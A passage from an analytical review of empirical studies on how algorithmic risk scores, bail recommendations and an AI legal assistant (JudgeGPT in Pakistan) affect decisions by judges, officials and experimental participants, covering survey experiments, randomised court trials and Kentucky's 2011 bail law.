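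This comparison doesn't test whether the scandal explains the result for names, because the civil servants differed from the citizens in study 2 in several other ways. They were professionals, their average age was 55 rather than 47, and only 28.5% were women, compared with 47.8% of the citizens. A survey panel with links to the government invited them, which may have made them careful not to appear prejudiced. They also all saw the version in which the low scorer had the best written evaluation, while only some of the citizens did.

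Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that training or a wish to look unprejudiced could explain the result. They find the scandal a more plausible explanation, partly because other research has found discrimination among trained officials too. But they surveyed no civil servants before the scandal and no citizens after it, so they can't separate the effect of the scandal from that of the job. Repeating the survey with civil servants years later would help, because if the scandal only made them more alert for a time, the gap between the names should shrink or reverse as memories fade. A gap caused by a wish to look unprejudiced to a government panel should persist.

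### How often people change their minds

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, measured how often advice changes a prediction. Their 103 American participants, most of whom had served on a jury, each read short descriptions of 50 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where judges use a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw the prediction of a program similar to COMPAS, knowing that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer.

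Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, after seeing the program's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as 7% and take it as evidence that advice has modest effects in the laboratory. However, participants had already agreed with the program in 71.7% of cases, so they had little reason to change those predictions. They disagreed in 1,458 cases and switched to the program's answer in 340 of them, or 23%. The other 50 changes were all from agreement to disagreement. The advice therefore looks considerably weaker when all cases are counted than when only the initial disagreements are.

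The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that lenient advice was more persuasive. Participants changed 8.45% of their predictions when the program predicted no new crime and 5.7% when it predicted one. But they disagreed with the lenient predictions more often to begin with. The published totals imply the following:

- When the program predicted no new crime, participants initially disagreed in 1,149 cases and gave way in about 253, or 22%.
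- When it predicted a new crime, they initially disagreed in 309 cases and gave way in about 87, or 28%.

By this measure, the harsh predictions were slightly more persuasive, but the cases in the two groups differed, so the 6-point gap may not mean much. Still, participants resisted lenient predictions at least as often as harsh ones, even though they had no voters or newspapers to fear. So if judges override "release" more readily than "detain", that does not by itself confirm the theory that they do so because they fear blame.

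With the program's advice, participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, and they would have done better by copying the program every time. This is a common result. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, participants saw only the information the program used, so they had no other information to justify overriding it.

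In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told new participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This made no detectable difference to how often they changed their predictions, and neither did whether the program got most of the early cases right or wrong. If watching a tool fail made people distrust it, those who saw the early mistakes should have followed it less. But each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

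### Whether a score makes people care more about risk

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tests whether seeing a risk score changes how much a given level of risk matters to people, as well as their estimate of the risk. Supporters of risk assessments often say that the scores give officials better information and leave the choice of values to them. If so, a judge who learns that a defendant's risk is 20% rather than 30% would use the new number and weigh it against the defendant's liberty as she always has.

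A person might detain more defendants after seeing scores either because she thinks they are more dangerous or because she has become less willing to take chances. Comparing decisions with and without a score can't distinguish between these explanations. Green and Chen therefore randomly assigned 2,140 online participants to see a score or not, and to either predict each person's risk or decide what to do. About half worked on bail and the rest on government loans for home improvements. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and came with no recommendation. Green and Chen then used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate the risk that the deciding participants perceived.

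For bail, they fitted a curve for the chance of detention at each level of perceived risk. With *r* as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points (so 30% is 3), the curves were

*without a score: log-odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r*

*with a score: log-odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r*

At a perceived risk of 30%, the estimated detention rate is about 28% without a score and 22% with one. At 60%, the rates are about 70% and 79%. Below a perceived risk of about 42%, people who saw scores were more lenient than those who didn't, and above it they were harsher.

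This change widened the racial gap in detention even though participants detained fewer defendants of both races. Participants who saw the scores estimated the average risk at 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. The white average is further below the crossing point than the Black average, so white defendants gained more from the extra leniency. In Green and Chen's simulations, the change in how people weighed risk cut the detention rate by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which increased the gap from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

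Whether this was harmful depends on what one wants from a bail system. A steeper curve is closer to applying a single cut-off consistently. In the simulations, the same change raised the share of decisions that matched what defendants did from 57.7% to 60.4%. Green and Chen object that how much weight to give risk as against liberty is a matter of public policy, and that a tool which changes this weight does so without a democratic decision. They also note that participants seemed unaware of the change. People who saw the scores paid more attention to risk in their decisions, but afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on it.

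The effect on loans was larger. The scores lowered participants' average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The simulations suggest that this change alone would have reduced the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%, but it rose slightly to 23.2%. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without a score and 18.8% with one. Green and Chen conclude that the scores made people more cautious at every level of risk, which cancelled out the benefit of the better predictions.

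A weak point in this conclusion is that the predictions and the decisions came from different people. Green and Chen couldn't ask one person for both, because asking about risk would have made her think about it. The people making predictions earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason to pay attention to the scores. The people deciding on loans had no such bonus. If they paid less attention to the scores, they would have kept seeing applicants as riskier than Green and Chen assumed they did, and they would look more cautious than they were. Someone who ignored the scores completely would have kept rejecting about 22% of applicants, which is close to what happened.

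People can't all have ignored the scores, because applicants whose perceived risk fell further tended to fare better. Some neglect of the scores could still explain part of the apparent caution. This seems less of a concern for bail, where the scores lowered average predictions by less than 2 points and detentions also fell. Either way, giving people much better predictions about loan applicants did not lead them to approve more loans.

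### Experiments with judges

Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Showing them a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. In a smaller experiment, 83 law students who saw a risk assessment gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Neither experiment measured perceived risk, so we can't tell whether the assessment changed what participants believed about the defendants or how much they cared about risk. The judges may also have adhered selectively, taking a high risk score more seriously when the defendant was poor.

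The experiment with judges is useful because most of the others used members of the public. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using the public because judges differ in their experience with risk tools and come from courts with different attitudes to bail, which would make the effect of the advice harder to isolate. Testing the public is a reasonable way to find out whether advice can influence people at all. But if prior experience changes how judges respond, a court also needs to know about that effect before it buys a tool.

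There is some evidence that judges and lay people make similar mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list vignette experiments in which jurors and professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, question framing and bias against outsiders. Green and Chen add that financial professionals have shown some biases more strongly than lay people. They also cite evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than lay people do, and other evidence that incorrect predictions make expert judgements worse. So there is no reason to assume that professionals would behave like the public but make fewer mistakes.

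Results from invented cases can also match decisions in real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a simple rule using only two factors best accounted for the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in records from two British courts. This supports using invented cases to study how judges combine facts, though neither study involved a risk tool.

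### Warnings and other safeguards

Courts and agencies often try to keep officials from relying too much on a tool by telling them about its limits. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a warning with the risk assessments that judges use in sentencing. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes.

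The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions about bail, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the study. Participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings in plain language and added that the program's predictions were not very accurate.

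One plausible reason is that a general warning doesn't show which predictions are wrong. A person who knows that a program is wrong about a third of the time may trust all its predictions a little less, but that changes her decision only in close cases.

Teaching people about the tool in advance has a similar weakness. Before they began, Green and Chen's participants read about what the algorithm predicted, what data its designers had trained it on and how accurate it was, and they had to answer questions to show they understood. This training didn't stop the scores from affecting how they weighed risk. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have been larger without the training, because all the participants who saw scores received it.

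Another safeguard against bad advice is to make officials decide before they see it. Everyone in the experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did this, and in the first study they kept their own answer in 77% of the cases where the program disagreed. Deciding first may have helped them resist the advice, but no group saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much. Resisting was also often a mistake, because the program was more accurate overall and so must have been right more often than the participants when the two disagreed. Deciding first can therefore also keep people from using good advice.

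A rule like Kentucky's, which required judges to give a reason only when they refused a recommendation, makes disagreeing take a little more effort. A third study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gives some idea of how such a deterrent might affect decisions, although it used money instead of paperwork. Participants were paid under several schemes, with 20 people on each. Neither paying them for accuracy nor paying them more for avoiding one kind of mistake than the other had a detectable effect on how often they changed their predictions after seeing the advice. The unequal payments did affect their first answers. People who stood to lose most by wrongly predicting a crime predicted one 6.8 percentage points less often, and people who stood to lose most by missing a crime predicted one 10.9 points more often.

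Two of the schemes rewarded agreement with the program. In both, a participant earned £0.10 for every answer that matched the program's, right or wrong, and the schemes differed in what happened when the answer didn't match:

- Under the "strong" scheme, the participant earned £0.20 for being right and lost £0.50 for being wrong.
- Under the "weak" scheme, she earned £0.50 for being right and lost £0.20 for being wrong.

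If *q* is the chance that her own answer is right, disagreeing under the strong scheme pays better only when

*0.20q − 0.50(1 − q) > 0.10*

which means that *q* must be above about 86%. This is much like the penalty for contradicting advice in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Under the weak scheme the same calculation gives about 43%, so a participant who wanted the most money should sometimes have disagreed even when she thought the program was probably right.

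Participants changed 7.6% of their predictions without any payment. The weak scheme raised this by 6.2 percentage points and the strong scheme by 7.9, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had worked out the best strategy, the two schemes should have affected them quite differently. They may have responded mainly to the idea that agreement earned money. The figures also count changes in both directions, so some of the extra changes could have been away from the program's answer, particularly under the weak scheme.

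Accuracy was 64.5% under the strong scheme and 61.6% without payment. Pressure to agree may have helped here because the program was better than the participants, who had no private knowledge. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, judges have such knowledge, and the pressure leads them to ignore it.

McLaughlin and Spiess aimed advice at uncertain cases in their hiring experiment. Unlike a warning, this approach doesn't require people to judge for themselves when a tool is reliable, which Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, and others had found people do poorly. Green and Chen (2021) summarize that research as showing that advice can make predictions more accurate, but that people usually depart from it at the wrong times.

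### What an invented case leaves out

For the study of recommendations, the most important omission from these experiments is the risk to an official's career. Participants could not lose an election because a defendant they released had committed a crime, so a recommendation could not protect them from blame. If Albright is right that this protection is one of the main ways recommendations influence judges, these experiments will tend to underestimate that influence, and a small effect in a survey would be compatible with a large one in Kentucky.

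Participants also save little work by relying on a score. Those in Green and Chen's 2021 experiment took 19 minutes on average, including the tutorial and questionnaires, to make 30 decisions or 40 predictions. That is less than 40 seconds per case, faster than many bail hearings. But each case was a short profile with seven facts, so skipping it and relying on the score would have saved only a few seconds, far less than an official with a thick file would save. Experiments with short profiles therefore provide little evidence about how caseload affects reliance on scores, even when participants work quickly.

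The short profiles may also make people look better at predicting than they are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants usually receive only facts relevant to risk, in the same format every time, while judges deal with police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments. In some experiments, participants, unlike judges, also learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Both features can improve people's unaided predictions, leaving less room for advice to help.

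Participants in most of these experiments had only one adviser, but a judge often hears from several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when they set bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An experiment with a single adviser can't show how a new risk tool would affect decisions in a court like that, where it might have little effect because judges already follow the prosecutor, or a large effect if the prosecutor starts to follow the tool.

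Many participants also only make predictions, not decisions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that results from online workers who only predict may not apply to experts who have to decide. Green and Chen's results suggest why this matters. The loan scores changed predictions a great deal but hardly changed rejections, so a researcher who measured only predictions would have expected many more approvals.

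The frequency of bad advice is also artificial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc built a conflict between the score and the written evaluation into every case, and each participant made only one decision. An official who has watched a tool give sensible answers for months may stop looking for conflicts, and so might miss one at work that they would notice in a survey. A session of less than half an hour also leaves little time to form the kind of habit that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* models.

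Green and Chen recommend experiments with lay people as an early check, then with experts before an agency adopts a tool. They reason that evidence from actual use usually comes from systems that have been running for years, by which time a fault may have affected many people. For instance, an agency considering risk scores for loans could take their result as a reason to test whether its own loan officers would approve more applicants after seeing lower scores.

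## Randomised trials in courts and agencies

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which real cases come with a recommendation, or which officials can use a tool. Because the cases are real, a judge's decision can send someone to jail, or lead to press coverage of someone she released. Random assignment also makes the cases with and without the tool similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. A court that only compared its bail decisions before and after adopting a tool couldn't separate the tool's effect from that of a new prosecutor or an overcrowded jail.

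Researchers can randomise either cases or officials. If they randomise cases, the same judge can decide some with the tool and some without it, so researchers can compare her decisions with her own rather than with those of a stricter or more lenient colleague. But a judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may start to follow the same pattern in cases without one, which would make the tool look less influential than it is. Randomising officials mostly avoids this problem but requires many of them, because in a small trial chance could put most of the strict judges in the same group.

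### One tool in two states

The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or sex. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the points for each factor appear to come from a statistical model, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools, including this one, in which accuracy scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who didn't, such a tool gives the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time.

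Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial in Wisconsin, which randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. They describe the analysis as comparing the same judge's decisions with and without the tool. The large number of cases gives a fairly good picture of the tool's effect on decisions in this court, but it doesn't compensate for the small number of judges, because a different judge might ignore the tool or follow it every time.

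*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same tool in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The researchers randomised defendants, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Utah judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing, so they don't hear from the defendant or the lawyers. The file contains the charges and a sworn account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two from the officer. The judge can also look up the defendant's criminal record online. For defendants in one group, the judge also received the tool's scores and recommendation.

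The table compares the two trials. "Released" means that the judge didn't require cash bail, although some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. The percentages come from the published totals, and the Utah figures are approximate.

| | Wisconsin, advice hidden | Wisconsin, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 | about 5,000 | about 4,800 |
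| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Released when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Released when the tool did not | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Released overall | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |

In both states, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, even though the adherence rates were far apart.

In the Wisconsin trial, when the tool recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation made the judge about 8 percentage points less likely to release the defendant. When it recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation made release 3 or 4 points more likely, though chance could more easily explain this smaller effect. Assuming the recommendations never led the judge to do the opposite of what they advised, they changed about 50 of the 948 decisions, roughly 28 towards cash bail and 21 towards a signature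 bond.

In Utah the tool made judges more lenient. It recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges who hadn't seen the recommendation released fewer than one defendant in five. Showing it to them led to about 250 more releases than expected for a group of that size. The Wisconsin judge was already more lenient than the tool, so there was less room for it to increase leniency. Whether a tool raises or lowers the number of people in jail therefore depends partly on how strict the judges already were.

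In Utah, judges who saw the tool's recommendation refused 72% of release recommendations, but released only 16% of defendants when the tool recommended something else. Judges who hadn't seen the advice made the same choices 80% and 15% of the time, so nearly all of the imbalance came from the judges' own strictness rather than from fear of being blamed for contradicting harsh advice. Seeing the advice made the imbalance slightly smaller.

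Albright's model predicts that harsh advice makes judges less willing to release people. The Wisconsin result fits this prediction, but the Utah result doesn't. Utah is a somewhat imperfect test of the model, because the second category there covers every recommendation other than simple release, and a judge may not read all of them as advice to be harsh.

Neither trial separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In Utah, judges received a document listing the scores, the nine facts behind them, the events in the defendant's record that produced those facts, and the recommendation. A judge who would not otherwise have looked up the record might release a defendant because the document shows that he has no convictions, and she might have done so even without the recommendation. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every judge the scores and the record,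 and randomly choose which judges also get the recommendation.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Changing 5 or 6 decisions in every 100 is modest in that sense, but it affected 250 people in one arm of one trial, and few other changes to a court's paperwork would affect as many.

### Did the decisions get better?

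In Wisconsin, 18% of defendants missed court, 25% faced a new criminal charge or arrest and 5% a violent one. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at each outcome separately and found no significant change in the judge's error rate when she saw the recommendation. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, according to a summary by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

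Ben-Michael and colleagues' method for dealing with unseen outcomes, explained earlier, also lets the two kinds of error have different costs. Let *w* be the cost of a needless cash bail decision divided by the cost of releasing someone who misbehaves, which is the same as *a / b* in the earlier examples. The change in the cost of errors is then

*(increase in bad releases) − w × (increase in good releases)*

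where a good release is one after which the defendant behaves well. Every extra good release means one fewer needless cash bail decision, so courts can calculate the result from what they observe. Suppose that, out of every 100 cases, a tool leads to 1 more bad release and 2 more good ones. If both errors cost the same, then *w* is 1 and the change is 1 − 2 = −1, an improvement. If a bad release costs four times as much as needless bail, *w* is 0.25 and the change is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the tool has made things worse. The error rates that Ben-Michael and colleagues report treat both errors as equally costly.

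The tool may have helped even though the result wasn't statistically significant. It changed about 50 of the 948 decisions. If two-thirds of those changes corrected a mistake and one-third introduced one, the error rate would have fallen by less than 2 percentage points. An improvement that small is hard to detect with 1,891 cases. Even for the simpler comparison of how often the judge agreed with the tool, the standard error was 2 points. The trial is better at ruling out large benefits, which were not very likely given how few decisions changed.

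More agreement with the formula would not necessarily have improved the judge's decisions, and adopting every recommendation would probably have led to more mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined what would have happened if the formula had decided every case alone. Randomisation alone isn't enough to answer this, because no court let the formula decide. When the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the formula would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's for missed court dates and new violent crime.

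These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the judge did not learn from the tool and apply the lesson in cases without a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, and they cite supporting evidence from the earlier analysis. The second is that the recommendation affected defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if, for example, a defendant behaved differently because the judge told him that a computer had classified him as a risk. Such an effect is less likely because the defendants did not know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data, and they present their results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

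There is also a question about what counts as a mistake. In the Wisconsin analysis, cash bail is correct if the defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and commits the same crime. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score has the same defect, because it estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing and leaves out whether bail would help. They divide defendants into four groups:

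- Some would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail.
- Some would commit a crime only if they did not get cash bail, so bail prevents it.
- Some would commit a crime either way.
- Some would commit a crime only if they did get cash bail, for instance (to take a case the paper doesn't discuss) because they lost their job while in jail.

Cash bail prevents crime only in the second group, and it does harm in the fourth. A high risk score covers both the second and third groups, since people in both would reoffend without cash bail. If most high-risk defendants belong to the third group, a judge who follows the tool closely will have a low error rate by the Wisconsin measure but prevent very little crime.

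A defendant either gets cash bail or doesn't, so nobody can observe which group he belongs to. To estimate the value of different decisions, Imai and colleagues have to assume they know everything that influenced the judge. This would be a bold assumption for a hearing, where the judge might react to how the defendant speaks. It is more reasonable in Utah, where the judge saw only a file and the researchers obtained its contents. They used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into numbers, so they could compare people whose arrests were described in similar ways.

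The published figures for Utah allow a simpler check that doesn't need this assumption. About 16% of defendants faced a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge didn't have the tool, and about 17% did when the judge had it. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. With the tool, judges released about 5 more people in every 100, and new crime did not detectably rise. But the figures are also compatible with a rise of up to about 2 percentage points, which some people would consider too much to accept for the additional releases.

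### An AI assistant for Pakistan's judges

A tool that helps judges with research and writing, which make up much of their work, may never recommend who should win. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested such a tool, JudgeGPT, in Pakistan's trial courts. They developed the chatbot with the country's Federal Judicial Academy, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes for matching words. It then uses the ten best passages to write an answer, with footnotes so the judge can check the sources.

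The trial covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered, and chance put each one in one of three groups:

- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and a course of six evening lectures on how to use it in their work.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

The first group is so large because the academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the training. Access alone did not lead to much use. Judges who got the tool with the general course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25 prompts on average, compared with about 56 logins and 212 prompts in the first group. In a later survey, 55% of the third group said they used GPT or a similar system in their work at least once or twice a week, so the trial compares judges who used more AI with judges who used less.

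The best-known result is that courts resolved 6.3% more cases. Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the three groups of judges on this measure. They instead compared districts where a large share of the judges got JudgeGPT and the special course in the first round, in March 2024, with districts where few or none did. The 6.3% is the difference between a district with the median share, about 20%, and a district with none. It amounts to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, on an average of about 29,200.

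The effect seems large for the amount of use. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% rise in a district's output, they must have resolved about 32% more cases on average. But the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, and judges who took the special course each sent a little over 200 prompts in the first 40 weeks, or about one for every five cases. Perhaps one good prompt can give a judge a template for dozens of orders, or the course itself made judges more efficient.

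Part of the gain could come from differences between districts. Early access to the tool was randomised among volunteers, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. A district with many keen volunteers would tend to have a larger share of early users and might have been about to speed up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with larger and smaller shares looked similar before the trial, and they adjusted for the number of judges and vacant posts. These checks make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out, particularly because the court records cover only one year after the tool arrived.

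Deciding cases faster could make the decisions worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, a decline that isn't statistically significant after the strictest corrections. This suggests that judges weren't rushing cases in a way that led many more people to appeal. It will take years to find out whether higher courts overturned more of the decisions.

The researchers also compared written opinions from before and after the trial. A language model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the special course, and 42% for judges without the tool. Experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. The opinions came from coursework that judges submitted themselves, and the comparison covers only 259 judges. A statistical test designed for this kind of data could not rule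 out that the improvement was due to chance.

The study's main results don't measure which side wins. The closest measure is a check for biased language. A language model scored opinions for hostility towards women and favour towards Islam, and the scores showed no clear change. But judges could start deciding more cases for landlords or the prosecution without changing the tone of their opinions. If the courts recorded results by judge, researchers could check for this shift by comparing how often each side won in the three groups.

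The results might change. In nearly 60% of their prompts, judges asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about another fifth, they had already made a decision and wanted help writing or editing it. In the remaining fifth, they asked which decision was right, or had JudgeGPT write the reasoning or an entire order with little input of their own. JudgeGPT's answer to a prompt of this last kind is a recommendation, whatever its designers intended. If judges in the first group used JudgeGPT this way as often as the others, each of them did so about 40 times.

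Ordinary research could also affect results. In an Irish trial by Neil Thompson and colleagues, new Wikipedia articles about court cases changed what judges cited. A judge can only rely on a precedent she knows about, so Wikipedia can influence her without recommending a verdict. JudgeGPT chooses ten passages from more than 129,000 documents and may miss a precedent worded differently from the judge's question. The special course taught judges to check the tool's sources, which should help them catch an invented or misquoted case, but they would need a separate search to find a case the tool had missed.

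### Two scores for the same applicant

In the trials so far, some officials had a tool and others did not. Lee and colleagues gave every official a score but varied which score they saw. They worked with a selective American university that used a program to score applicants' chances of admission from 1 to 10. The university wanted to know how much the scores influenced its staff. The most direct test, showing staff some applicants' files with scores that were too low, would have been unfair to those applicants.

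The researchers got around this by building two models with the same method, one trained on a single year of past admissions decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and these scores were 2 points apart on average. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Some applicants got the higher of their two scores, but nobody got a score from a model that the researchers knew to be worse.

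Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (standard error 0.33). If officers were relying heavily on the scores, larger gaps between the two should have had larger effects, but the effects followed no clear pattern. Showing the first model's score seemed to reduce an applicant's chances when it was 3 points higher than the other, and to improve them when it was 4 points higher.

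Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. Their results rule out an average effect of more than about 1 percentage point. But so few of these applicants were admitted that an increase of 1 percentage point would raise a person's chances by about a quarter, which would matter a lot to someone whose two scores differed. The result is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

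The trial's results fit two explanations for the small effect. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have taken them seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. In the second case, a difference between 2 and 9 could still have changed their minds. The scores were also only a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and the university had no cut-off score for rejection. A score that came with "admit" or "reject" might have had more influence.

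The trial also shows that a correlation between scores and decisions can be misleading evidence of influence. Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, and Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores were "consequential inputs" to the decisions. But they had trained both models to predict admission, so the scores would have matched the decisions fairly well even if no officer had seen them. Similarly, if an agency finds that its staff usually agree with a tool trained on their own past decisions, that agreement doesn't show that the tool influenced them.

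A court could use the same method to study recommendations. It would need two equally accurate versions of its risk tool, perhaps built on data from different years. When one version recommended release and the other cash bail, the court would randomly choose which recommendation to show the judge. Many of these would be marginal cases, where a recommendation is most likely to affect the decision, and no defendant would be assessed with a tool known to be worse. The court would learn how much judges' decisions depend on which recommendation they see, but not what they would have decided without one.

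## What happened when the rules for recommending changed

Legislatures and agencies sometimes change the rules behind a recommendation overnight. The officials and the people they decide about stay much the same, so a sudden shift in decisions can show how much the advice matters. Researchers call this a natural experiment because nobody set it up as a study. It can cover a whole state and run for years, which few randomised trials do. But governments rarely change one thing at a time, so researchers have to work out what else changed along with the advice.

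### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky's recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail took effect on 8 June 2011. Albright calls the recommended decision "lenient bail" and measures how often judges made it in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. The checklist's questions, points and risk levels stayed the same throughout.

She first uses high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, to estimate what would have happened without the law. If judges had become more lenient for some other reason, such as overcrowded jails, they would probably have become more lenient with everyone. She therefore calculates

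*effect = (change for low and moderate risk) − (change for high risk)*

Before the law, judges gave lenient bail to 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The calculation gives a rise of 15 or 16 percentage points, about half of that 31%. Lenient bail became more common at every score that came with the recommendation. It rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 60% for defendants with no points, and by about 10 percentage points from a base of 18% for those with 13 points, the most a moderate-risk defendant could have.

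This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law. Albright finds no sign that they were diverging before June 2011, but she has less than three months of earlier data, because Kentucky had changed the checklist's points that March. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also made other changes. For many minor offences, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, which would have changed who came before a judge, so Albright removed those offences from her data from both before and after the law.

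Her other comparison looks only at defendants close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points came with a recommendation and those with 14 did not, though their predicted risks were almost the same. After the law took effect, 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, and those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get it.

Besides the recommendation, two other things differed at that line. Judges heard "moderate" about defendants just below it and "high" about those just above it, and about 60% of defendants just above the line had an earlier felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from the 12.7-point gap after the law leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, or about 40% of the base of 16%.

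### How much of the rise came from the recommendation

In June 2011, the law also began requiring judges to consider the risk level. Before then, pretrial officers could mention it to the judge but didn't have to. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing "low" or "moderate" for the first time. Both of Albright's estimates include any such effect, so they are upper bounds on the effect of the recommendation alone.

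To find out how far they overstate it, she splits the gap at the cut-off into parts. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", and *F* the effect of the difference in felony convictions, all in percentage points. Let *s* be the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level before the law. Then

*after the law: R + L + F = 12.7*

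*before the law: s × L + F = 6.5*

*difference: R + (1 − s) × L = 6.2*

If judges had always used the risk level, *s* would be 1 and the whole 6.2 points would belong to the recommendation.

Albright estimates *s*, the share of cases in which judges used the risk label before the law, by comparing defendants just on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. These defendants get different labels but the same recommendation. After the law, those just on the "low" side were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail, up from 7.9 points before it. If the label had the same effect on every judge who heard it, judges used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).

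With *s* at 0.8, the equation for the period before the law limits *L* to at most 8.1 points, because judges are very unlikely to have been harsher on defendants for having fewer felony convictions. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 points (6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1) and 6.2 points, which is an increase in lenient bail of about 30% to 40% from the base of 16%.

The lower end of this range is less certain than it looks because it depends on the 80% figure. That figure depends on the difference between 9.9 and 7.9 points, which is not statistically significant and relies on the short period before the law. If judges had actually used the risk level in 60% of cases, the same equations would put the lower end at 1.9 points. At 50%, the range would include zero.

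Albright also has a check that doesn't require an estimate of *s*. It looks only at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no points on the checklist, meaning no missed court dates, no pending case and no convictions. They make up 7% of all cases. A judge on the phone could tell at once that such a person was low risk, so hearing the word "low" should have made little difference. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

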